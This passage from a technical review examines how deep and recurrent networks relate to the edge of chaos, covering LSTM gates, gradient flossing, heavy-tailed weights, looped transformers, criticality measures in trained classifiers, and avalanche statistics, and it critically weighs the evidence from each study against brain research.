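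**Gates.** A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, has separate memory cells. In its modern form, a cell's value c changes as

c(t) = f c(t−1) + i u(t)

where u(t) is the new content and the gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from its input and activity. With f = 0.999, a cell keeps 90% of its value over 100 steps. With f = 0.5, it keeps 0.1% over ten. The network can therefore be neutral while it needs a memory and forget it afterward. Closing the gate i also keeps new noise out, so gates ease the dilemma between robust storage and usable gradients.

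Minmin Chen, Jeffrey Pennington and Samuel Schoenholz (2018) extended mean-field theory to a simple gated network. They calculated the longest time over which a random network can remember an input and found that this time predicts which networks can train. Networks with gates trained from a much broader range of starting weights than networks without them, so gates, like skip connections, reduced the need for tuning. Their gated network performed about as well as more complicated ones on a language task.

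### Gradient flossing

These designs do not guarantee neutrality once training has changed the weights. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, instead pushes the Lyapunov exponents toward zero directly, by gradient descent on

λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²

where λ₁ to λₖ are the k largest exponents. To calculate them, he follows k small disturbances at right angles to one another through the network. They soon begin to turn toward the direction that stretches most, so he regularly restores the right angles and records how much each disturbance has grown. This also avoids computing the long product of Jacobians, whose entries can become too large or too small to represent accurately.

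Pushing several exponents toward zero keeps error signals similar in size across directions. If one direction has an exponent of 0 and another has −0.2, their error signals differ by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, after 40 steps, and training gets almost no information from the second direction.

Engelken trained tanh networks of 80 neurons that started at the critical gain of 1. In one task, the network had to repeat a stream of random numbers after a fixed delay. Ordinary networks trained reliably only up to a delay of about 20 steps, while networks flossed before training managed 40. A rough calculation suggests why the critical gain isn't enough. The network has to hold one number for each step of the delay, but in a network of the same size without an activation function, only about 16 of the 80 directions keep at least 10% of a disturbance for 20 steps, and about 9 keep that much for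 40.

In a harder task, the network had to report whether two past bits differed, one from d steps back and the other from d/2 steps back. The table shows its accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training | d = 40 | d = 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No flossing | chance | chance |
| Flossing before training | better than chance | chance |
| Flossing before training and again after 500 epochs | better than chance | above 80% |

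Longer delays required more exponents near zero. Flossing all 80 exponents before training still didn't solve the hardest versions, so repeating the flossing during training mattered. Constraining only the largest eigenvalue of the weights, or the Jacobian of each step, didn't help as much. Engelken concludes that it matters how successive Jacobians combine.

Too much neutrality can also hurt performance. Results sometimes got worse when flossing continued throughout training. Engelken interprets this as a trade-off between long memory and the nonlinear calculation that a task needs. He tested only small networks on artificial tasks. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of exponents, so flossing all of them would require a lot of computation in a large network.

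### Heavy-tailed weights

The standard theory assumes Gaussian weights, which are rarely extreme, but connection strengths in the brain are heavy-tailed, with a few far stronger than the rest. For infinitely large tanh networks with heavy-tailed weights, mean-field theory predicts chaos at any gain. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) showed in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* that finite networks nevertheless change from silence to chaos at a critical gain. This gain falls slowly as the network grows, because a larger network contains more extreme weights.

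In simulations of networks of 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 neurons, the largest Lyapunov exponent rose steeply once the gain passed the critical value if the weights were Gaussian. With heavier tails it rose more slowly, so the network stayed near the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains. With the heaviest tails, the exponent eventually fell again and the network became stable. A circuit with heavy-tailed connections might therefore not need precise tuning.

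The heavier tails that made the network robust also limited its memory. They left fewer exponents near zero, and so fewer slow directions in which the network could hold information. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz suggest that heavy-tailed circuits suit tasks that need few dimensions, such as choosing between two options, while a network that stores many independent memories would need more neurons or more nearly Gaussian weights. This is a prediction, because they studied only untrained networks.

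### Attention in a loop

A transformer becomes recurrent if it applies the same attention layer repeatedly. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, trained such models to solve Sudoku puzzles and tested them on harder ones, with as few as 17 digits filled in. The models applied the layer 16 times, each time adding the original puzzle back in and normalizing the result.

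Models with high accuracy had exponents close to zero, and the largest exponent of the successful ones was about 0.1. At that rate, a small difference grows about fivefold over 16 repetitions, so these models were mildly chaotic. Models designed to settle into a fixed state had negative exponents and lower accuracy. Image and language models showed a similar pattern, and the language model's largest exponent was about 0.2.

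Normalization matters here because, like the correction in antisymmetric networks, it counteracts overshoot. It divides the activity by its size after every step, which exactly cancels the overshoot factor of √(1 + η²ω²) in the simplified rotating system with a single frequency.

Part of the comparison is weak. The models without normalization and those designed to settle were too unstable to train fully, so Tomihari and Karakida trained them for only one epoch, which may partly explain their low accuracy. They also estimated each exponent from 16 steps on one randomly chosen example. Their further experiments provide better evidence. Adding a penalty that made the models settle more lowered both the exponents and the accuracy, while encouraging the largest singular value of each weight matrix to stay near 1 improved accuracy. The models had no MLP blocks, which practical looped transformers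 do have.

### Training without backpropagation through time

If vanishing gradients prevent training from finding networks with long memories, a method that doesn't send gradients through time might find them. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) introduces such a method, called supervised memory training. One transformer compresses the past into a memory, and another predicts what comes next from that memory. The recurrent network then learns only single steps, producing each memory from the previous one and the next input. A short final phase runs the recurrent network on its own memories and corrects the errors that build up.

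The researchers compared the new method with backpropagation through time on children's stories, on handwritten digits presented as sequences of 784 pixels, and on artificial memory tasks. It did better on all the artificial tasks. It needed about the same amount of data as backpropagation on the stories and clearly less on the digits, where a network has to remember pixels from hundreds of steps earlier.

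Backpropagation through time mostly produced networks with negative largest Lyapunov exponents, which lose information about earlier inputs. The new method, including the final phase, almost always produced exponents near zero. Its training objective does not include Lyapunov exponents, so here neutral stability arose from learning to keep useful information. The link between neutral stability and performance is still a correlation, since the researchers did not move the exponents away from zero to see whether performance suffered.

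Networks near the edge are also harder to run in parallel. One way to speed up backpropagation through time is to guess the network's states at all time steps at once, then correct the guesses repeatedly. The corrections converge reliably only if disturbances shrink. In some of the researchers' runs, this method suddenly became unstable during training. Supervised memory training avoids the problem because it never solves for the whole sequence of states.

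## What has the comparison with brains added to network design?

The comparison with brains has added new ways to measure networks and a few experimental training methods. The rules that made very deep networks trainable came from engineers' attempts to get networks to learn and from mathematics that theoretical neuroscientists had used on idealized circuits, rather than from brain recordings.

### Where the design rules came from

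The initialization rules of LeCun, Glorot and Bengio, and He and colleagues rest on calculating how large signals or gradients become as they pass through an artificial network. Skip connections solved the practical problem of training deeper networks. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 to stop the inputs to each layer from drifting while earlier layers learned. A paper comparing batch normalization with the way real neurons adjust their excitability appeared in 2020, too late to have shaped the method.

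Brains had more influence on the choice of activation function. In 2011, Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio presented ReLU as a better model of biological neurons than tanh, but their argument was about single neurons and did not involve a balance point.

Theoretical neuroscience contributed more. David Sussillo and Larry Abbott had studied chaotic recurrent networks as models of brain circuits before they wrote *Random walk initialization for training very deep feedforward networks* (2014). They showed that the logarithm of the error signal's size follows a random walk in a random feedforward network, and they calculated the weight scale that removes the walk's drift. Their paper appeared two years before the mean-field papers on deep networks.

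For a linear network with N neurons per layer, the correction multiplies the weight variance by about 1 + 1/N, which adds 1.6% at 64 neurons and 0.1% at 1,024. Caesar notes that several groups have derived it, starting with mathematicians who studied products of random matrices in the 1980s, and that it "has not entered practice". His experiments suggest that this is because the gain is small. In networks with 32 layers of 64 neurons, the correction raised accuracy on MNIST from 94.4% to 94.5% with tanh and from 91.0% to 92.0% with ReLU. Practical networks are usually much wider, so the correction is smaller, and most have skip connections and normalization.

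Surya Ganguli, whose laboratory at Stanford works on both theoretical neuroscience and machine learning, co-wrote three of the main papers: Saxe and colleagues on orthogonal weights, Poole and colleagues on order and chaos, and Pennington and colleagues on dynamical isometry. The edge-of-chaos condition in the Poole paper goes back to a 1988 model by Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers. That model represents a neural circuit, but its connection strengths are chosen at random rather than measured.

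A review by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* gives a similar picture. It lists criticality among six principles of brain function that AI should adopt, but its main examples for deep networks are the mathematical analyses by Poole, Schoenholz, Pennington and their coworkers. It also describes Poole and colleagues' chaotic phase as the critical state, although the exponential growth in complexity that it cites occurs beyond the critical line. Its clearest case of a borrowed biological mechanism comes from reservoir computing, where only the readout learns. A group led by Zeng gave the connections short-term depression, a temporary weakening of synapses after heavy use, which automatically kept the network close to criticality.

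### Eighty image classifiers

Vock and Meisel, who work in computational neurology, looked for criticality in networks that other people had built and trained. They took 80 classifiers from TorchVision, a public library, all trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each one they calculated the largest Lyapunov exponent λ0 from the image to the output, and Σ = |1 − σ|, where σ is their branching parameter, output activity divided by input activity. Both λ0 and Σ are zero at the critical point.

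Newer models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between year and accuracy. They also tended to have lower Σ and λ0, whose correlations with year were −0.37 and −0.46. All the networks had positive exponents, and those with smaller exponents were more accurate. Vock and Meisel conclude that a decade of progress unintentionally moved networks toward criticality.

Many other things also improved during that decade, including data augmentation, optimizers and the length of training. If accuracy and λ0 were related only through the year, their correlation would still be about 0.72 × (−0.46) = −0.33. The observed relationship is probably stronger than that. In Vock and Meisel's statistical models, the criticality measures alone explain 32% to 50% of the variance in accuracy, against 7% to 20% for the number of parameters and modules. But the correlation of 0.72 between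 year and accuracy means the year alone accounts for about half of the variation in the accuracy ranking. The models include the type of architecture but not the year or the training recipe, so they can't show whether the exponent predicts anything the year doesn't.

The definition of the exponent also causes a problem. The exponent is the logarithm of the largest stretch factor, Λ0, divided by the number of modules in the network. If two networks both stretch a small change 100-fold, the exponent is 0.23 for one with 20 modules and 0.023 for one with 200. Depth alone can therefore make a network appear ten times closer to criticality. Vock and Meisel recognized this and found that Λ0 by itself also correlates with accuracy.

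Even so, Λ0 and σ depend on the scale of the output scores. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so doubling every score changes none of its answers. But it also doubles Λ0 and σ, so the network seems to have moved away from the critical point even though its hidden layers have not changed.

This matters for their comparison of training recipes, which is otherwise a better test because it holds the architecture fixed. TorchVision offers two sets of weights for many models, one close to the original paper and one from a recipe introduced in 2021. The new recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 points and lowered Σ by a median of 0.10, but the change in Σ varied a lot, with the middle half of the models spanning 0.46. The new recipe includes label smoothing, which trains a network to be less than fully confident and so discourages large scores. It could have improved accuracy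 and reduced Σ through separate effects.

None of the 80 networks had a negative exponent, so the comparison cannot show that accuracy peaks at an exponent of zero. It suggests at most that less sensitive classifiers do better.

Vock and Meisel also propose that designers use "finite-size scaling laws" to choose connection strengths. In their 1,000-layer test networks, with 25 to 1,600 neurons per layer, the critical strength fell with the width N roughly as N^(−0.545). Mean-field theory already predicts N^(−0.5) for these networks, because their weights were drawn from a fixed range without dividing by √N. Standard initialization rules already include this 1/√N scaling.

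### Training networks toward zero

To test cause and effect, Vock and Meisel added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + α(λt − λ0)²

where L_task is the ordinary loss, λt is the target exponent and α sets the strength of the penalty. They trained a tanh network with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 500 neurons, on handwritten digits. Ordinary training produced positive exponents from all four initializations they tried. With the penalty, the exponents stayed near zero and accuracy on new digits was significantly higher. Among targets of −0.2, 0 and 0.2, accuracy peaked when the network ended up near zero and the penalty was moderate.

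This is better evidence than the historical trend, because they changed the exponent themselves. But the network has only three layers of weights, so signals had little chance to fade or explode. An exponent of ±0.2 per layer gives a total stretch of 1.8 or 0.55. At this depth, the penalty mainly limits how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the image. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun had already improved accuracy on new data in 1992 with a related penalty, on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, without reference to criticality. Ordinary networks already reach about 98% on this task, which leaves little room for improvement. When Vock and Meisel moved to nine hidden layers in 2026, a rule that kept the exponents near zero reduced accuracy.

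Their test of continual learning is more demanding. The network learned 2,000 tasks in a row, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Under ordinary training it gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, a problem called loss of plasticity, and its exponent rose. An existing remedy, continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful neurons, preserved accuracy and kept the exponent closer to zero.

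The penalty preserved accuracy equally well, and the results of both methods fell on a single curve of accuracy against the exponent. Vock and Meisel conclude that the relationship is causal and that both methods control distance from criticality. But weights tend to grow over a long series of tasks, and larger weights raise the exponent. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, also reduces loss of plasticity, so comparing the penalty with weight decay would show whether the balance point matters or only the size of the weights.

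Their last test concerns model collapse, the loss of quality when models train on the output of earlier models. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and generates new ones, on handwritten digits. They then trained each new generation on images from the previous one, for 40 generations. Without the penalty, the exponents were slightly positive at first, approached zero around generations 15 to 25 and then suddenly became negative. At the same time, all generated images became alike. A classifier trained on images from the final generations was 10% accurate without the penalty, no better than guessing, and 94.7% accurate with it.

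Vock and Meisel call this the first principled solution to model collapse, but the negative exponent may only be another description of the collapse. A generator that produces the same image from every input erases the differences between inputs, so its exponent has to be strongly negative. A penalty that keeps the exponent near zero prevents that outcome. The unpenalized network was also near the critical point just before it collapsed, so being there briefly did not protect it. The experiment shows that the penalty prevents one kind of collapse in one small model. Language models trained on their own output usually lose variety long before they produce the same text every time.

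### Avalanches in random networks

In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (revised October 2026), Arsham Ghavasieh, John Beggs and coworkers applied the tests for neuronal avalanches, which Beggs co-discovered, to artificial networks. An artificial neuron always has some output, so they had to choose a threshold below which a signal counts as silence. They fed a weak random input into an untrained tanh network and recorded the signal strength, √q, in each layer. The avalanche lasts as long as the signal is stronger than the input. Its duration D is the number of layers it lasts, and its size S is the total excess over the input strength across those layers.

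Ghavasieh and colleagues collected about 4 million avalanches at each width in networks with 3,000 layers, 25 to 1,000 neurons per layer and no biases. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws, and in wide networks the exponents approached 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. The fitted growth of size with duration also nearly satisfied the crackling-noise relation. Ghavasieh and colleagues assign these networks to the same class as Barkhausen noise, the crackle of a magnet whose magnetization changes in small jumps.

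The power laws were partly a result of tuning. Narrow networks needed a weight variance slightly above 1, and the researchers chose the value that gave the straightest line on a logarithmic plot. That is a normal way to locate a critical point, but it means the power laws can't show that an ordinary network is near one.

They then examined three untrained residual networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152. Layers in these networks differ in width and function, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each layer from 10,000 calibration runs. The power laws were less clean. The exponent γ, which describes how average size grows with duration, was about 2, as in a branching process. The researchers conclude that ResNets operate near a critical point. But the networks were untrained, and batch normalization adapts to the data only during training.

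### A random walk with the same exponents

Caesar gives a simpler explanation of the exponents 1.34 and 1.53. In a finite-width network at the edge of chaos, the logarithm of the distance between two signals is a random walk without drift. An avalanche is then a stretch of layers in which the walk stays above its starting point, and the statistics of such stretches are well known.

The sizes of critical avalanches in a branching process follow from the same kind of walk. The probability that the walk first returns to its starting point after n steps is proportional to n^(−3/2), so the duration exponent here is 1.5, and the share of stretches longer than n steps falls as 1/√n.

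A walk of n steps typically climbs to a height of about √n, so the area under it, which gives the avalanche's size, is about n × √n = n^(3/2). Avalanches longer than n are roughly those larger than S = n^(3/2), so the share of avalanches larger than S falls as S^(−1/3). The probability of a particular size is then proportional to S^(−4/3), and the size exponent is 1.33.

These exponents also satisfy the crackling-noise relation, because (1.5 − 1)/(1.333 − 1) = 1.5 and size grows as duration to the power 1.5. A series of coin tosses would therefore pass the stricter test. The table compares the exponents with those from brain research.

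| System | Size exponent | Duration exponent | Growth of size with duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained tanh networks | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.53 to 1.58 |
| Random walk without drift | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Critical branching process | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Slices of rat cortex | 1.5 | about 2 | not reported in 2003 |
| Later recordings | 1.5 to about 3 | 1.5 to about 3 | 1.1 to 1.3 |

The random networks match the random walk rather than the brain because their fluctuations depend differently on activity. In a branching process, fluctuations in the number of active neurons grow with the square root of that number. In a random network, each layer multiplies the signal by a random factor, so the logarithm of the signal changes in steps of about the same size at any signal strength.

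Caesar's derivation is for the distance between two signals, whereas Ghavasieh and colleagues measured the strength of one. The difference is small here, because in a tanh network without biases the strength of a signal is its distance from the zero signal. The weight variances they found by tuning also support the explanation. These variances exceeded 1 by 0.03 at 25 neurons and by 0.001 at 1,000, close to the corrections of 0.04 and 0.001 that remove the drift of the typical signal.

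The exponents therefore show that the typical signal neither grew nor shrank. But a product of independent random factors is enough to produce them, so they are not evidence that the neurons of a layer cooperate in bursts like those in cortex.

Caesar's result may be more useful to neuroscientists than the avalanche analysis is to engineers. He points out that the difference between typical and average growth should also appear in models of brain activity built from random factors. In a finite circuit, typical and average growth would have slightly different critical points, and a recording from a single animal would show the typical one.

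### Does susceptibility predict training?

Ghavasieh and colleagues also propose a new guide for initialization, susceptibility, which is the rate at which the steady signal strength √q* changes with the weight variance σw². They argue that it predicts training better than the edge of chaos does, because networks on the edge can train poorly when their biases are large. Without biases, the steady signal is zero up to σw² = 1 and then rises steeply. By their formula, the susceptibility is 1.0 at σw² = 1.1 and 3.5 at 1.01, and it goes to infinity as σw² approaches 1 from above.

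Biases smooth out this sharp change because they stop the signal from decaying to zero, whatever the weights are. The susceptibility then has a finite peak, which gets lower as the bias variance grows. The line of peaks meets the edge of chaos only at σw² = 1 and σb² = 0.

They trained tanh networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons on part of MNIST for 10 epochs, starting from many combinations of weight and bias variance. Training succeeded where susceptibility was high. As the bias variance increased, the successful range narrowed and moved to larger weight variances, and at σb² = 0.0063 no network trained. The position of the susceptibility peak correlated at 0.98 with the weight variance at which training began to succeed, and at 0.99 in a similar test on CIFAR-10. The height of the peak predicted the width of the successful range less well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.58.

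Compression could also explain these results. On the edge of chaos, curvature erases the differences between inputs at a rate κ that increases with the bias variance. At σb² = 0.0063, κ is about 0.04, so κL is about 11 for 300 layers, far above the limit of 2 that Caesar measured. Hayou and colleagues' rule for matching the biases to the depth also gives a much smaller bias variance for networks this deep. Deep networks with larger biases should fail whether the cause is compression or low susceptibility, so the experiment can't separate the two.

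Training also lasted only 2,000 steps and used a single learning rate. The researchers measured accuracy only on training images, because they wanted to know which networks could learn at all. Schoenholz and colleagues had trained tanh networks of up to 300 layers at a bias variance of 0.05, eight times larger, so the failure at 0.0063 may partly reflect the training setup.

In practice, the theory recommends almost the same initialization as LeCun's rule, which starts a tanh network very close to where its susceptibility is highest, just above σw² = 1 without biases.

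For ResNets, they varied the scale parameter of batch normalization, which multiplies the normalized activity. Their measure of activity changed abruptly at a scale of about 1. An earlier study had found good performance at scales from about 0.1 to 1 and worse performance above 1. The transition therefore marks the upper end of a tenfold range of good settings but does not identify the best one.

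### An artificial network with a mouse's statistics

The closest link to brain recordings comes from Morales, di Santo and Muñoz (2023). *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* starts from an experiment in which Carsen Stringer and colleagues showed mice 2,800 images while recording about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The group ranked the independent patterns of response by how much of the variation each explained. The share of the n-th pattern fell approximately as 1/n, so the tenth explained about a tenth as much as the first.

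Theory offers a reason for that rate. If the shares fell more slowly, tiny details would have so much influence that a small change in an image could change the response abruptly. If they fell faster, the neurons would use fewer dimensions than they could. To avoid abrupt changes, the shares for images with d independent features must fall at least as fast as n^(−μ), where μ = 1 + 2/d. The exponent μ is about 1 for very complex images, 1.25 for eight features and 1.5 for four. The mouse data were close to these limits.

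Morales and colleagues built a random recurrent network and showed it the same images one column of pixels at a time. They adjusted the strength of its connections and inputs while tracking its largest Lyapunov exponent. The network's responses matched those of the mice only when the exponent was close to zero, and the match also held for simplified images with eight or four features. They then trained only the network's readout to classify handwritten digits. The network was most accurate slightly on the stable side of the edge of chaos.

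This is evidence that a random network near the edge represents images in a way that resembles a brain. It is weaker evidence about design, because the network's internal connections were not trained. A fixed network can't adapt its weights to the task, so its starting point matters far more than a trained network's. The advantage of the stable side is also specific to this setup. In Toyoizumi and Abbott's calculation, erring on the chaotic side was better for remembering weak inputs.

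### Should a trained network stay near the balance point?

Researchers who use the word "criticality" for deep networks disagree about whether networks should stay critical after initialization. Vock and Meisel want them to stay critical throughout training. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to remain near criticality, because a task has its own characteristic scales that pull the network away. But they also suggest penalties that would steer training toward the near-critical region, and they cite Vock and Meisel's 80 models as evidence that architectures have converged on criticality.

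Feng, Zhang and Lai (2020), in *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, found that training itself moves networks toward the edge of chaos. They gave each network a late layer with one output per image pixel, so they could repeatedly feed that layer's output back in as a new image and check whether two slightly different starting images ended up the same or different.

A network with two hidden layers crossed from order to chaos as it learned to classify pictures of clothing. Its loss on new images was lowest after seven epochs, near the edge of chaos, and it overfitted more and more after that. A small convolutional network behaved similarly on CIFAR-10 and did best after five epochs. ResNets approached the edge from the chaotic side as they became more accurate. Some very deep DenseNets, which connect each layer to all later ones, stayed chaotic until weight decay and dropout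 brought them to the edge and reduced overfitting.

These results support a link between chaos and overfitting, but they don't show that being at the edge causes good performance. Weights usually grow during training, so a small network will cross the edge at some point, and its test loss will also reach a minimum at some point. Classifiers also don't process their own output hundreds of times in normal use.

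Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the critical state always helps. They cite work by Farrell and coworkers in which strongly chaotic recurrent networks learned better, and work by Oprisa and coworkers in which criticality did not arise spontaneously in standard deep networks.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things:

| Study | What the researchers followed | Networks | Best performance |
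|---|---|---|---|
| Vock and Meisel | a small change in an image, as far as the output scores | trained classifiers | smallest positive exponents, or zero with the penalty |
| Feng and colleagues | an image fed back through the network repeatedly | classifiers during training | near the edge of chaos |
| Ghavasieh and colleagues | the strength of one signal, layer by layer | networks before training | starting points with high susceptibility |
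| Morales and colleagues | the distance between two states over time | random recurrent network with a trained readout | slightly below the edge |

A network could be critical by one of these measures and far from critical by another. For example, a trained classifier might keep signal strength steady across its layers while its output scores are very sensitive to changes in the image.

Brain research may offer a better idea than a single critical point for the whole network, because criticality could be limited to some dimensions of its activity. In 2024, Woodrow Shew's laboratory reported critical dynamics in only a few dimensions of the activity in awake animals. Ghavasieh and colleagues mention the search for such critical subspaces as an alternative to expecting a whole trained network to be critical. The idea fits recurrent networks, which need only some neutral directions. To look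 for the same pattern in a deep classifier, researchers would have to compare directions that separate the categories with directions that only reflect lighting or noise. The branching ratio and the largest Lyapunov exponent can't reveal this pattern, because each reduces the network to one number.
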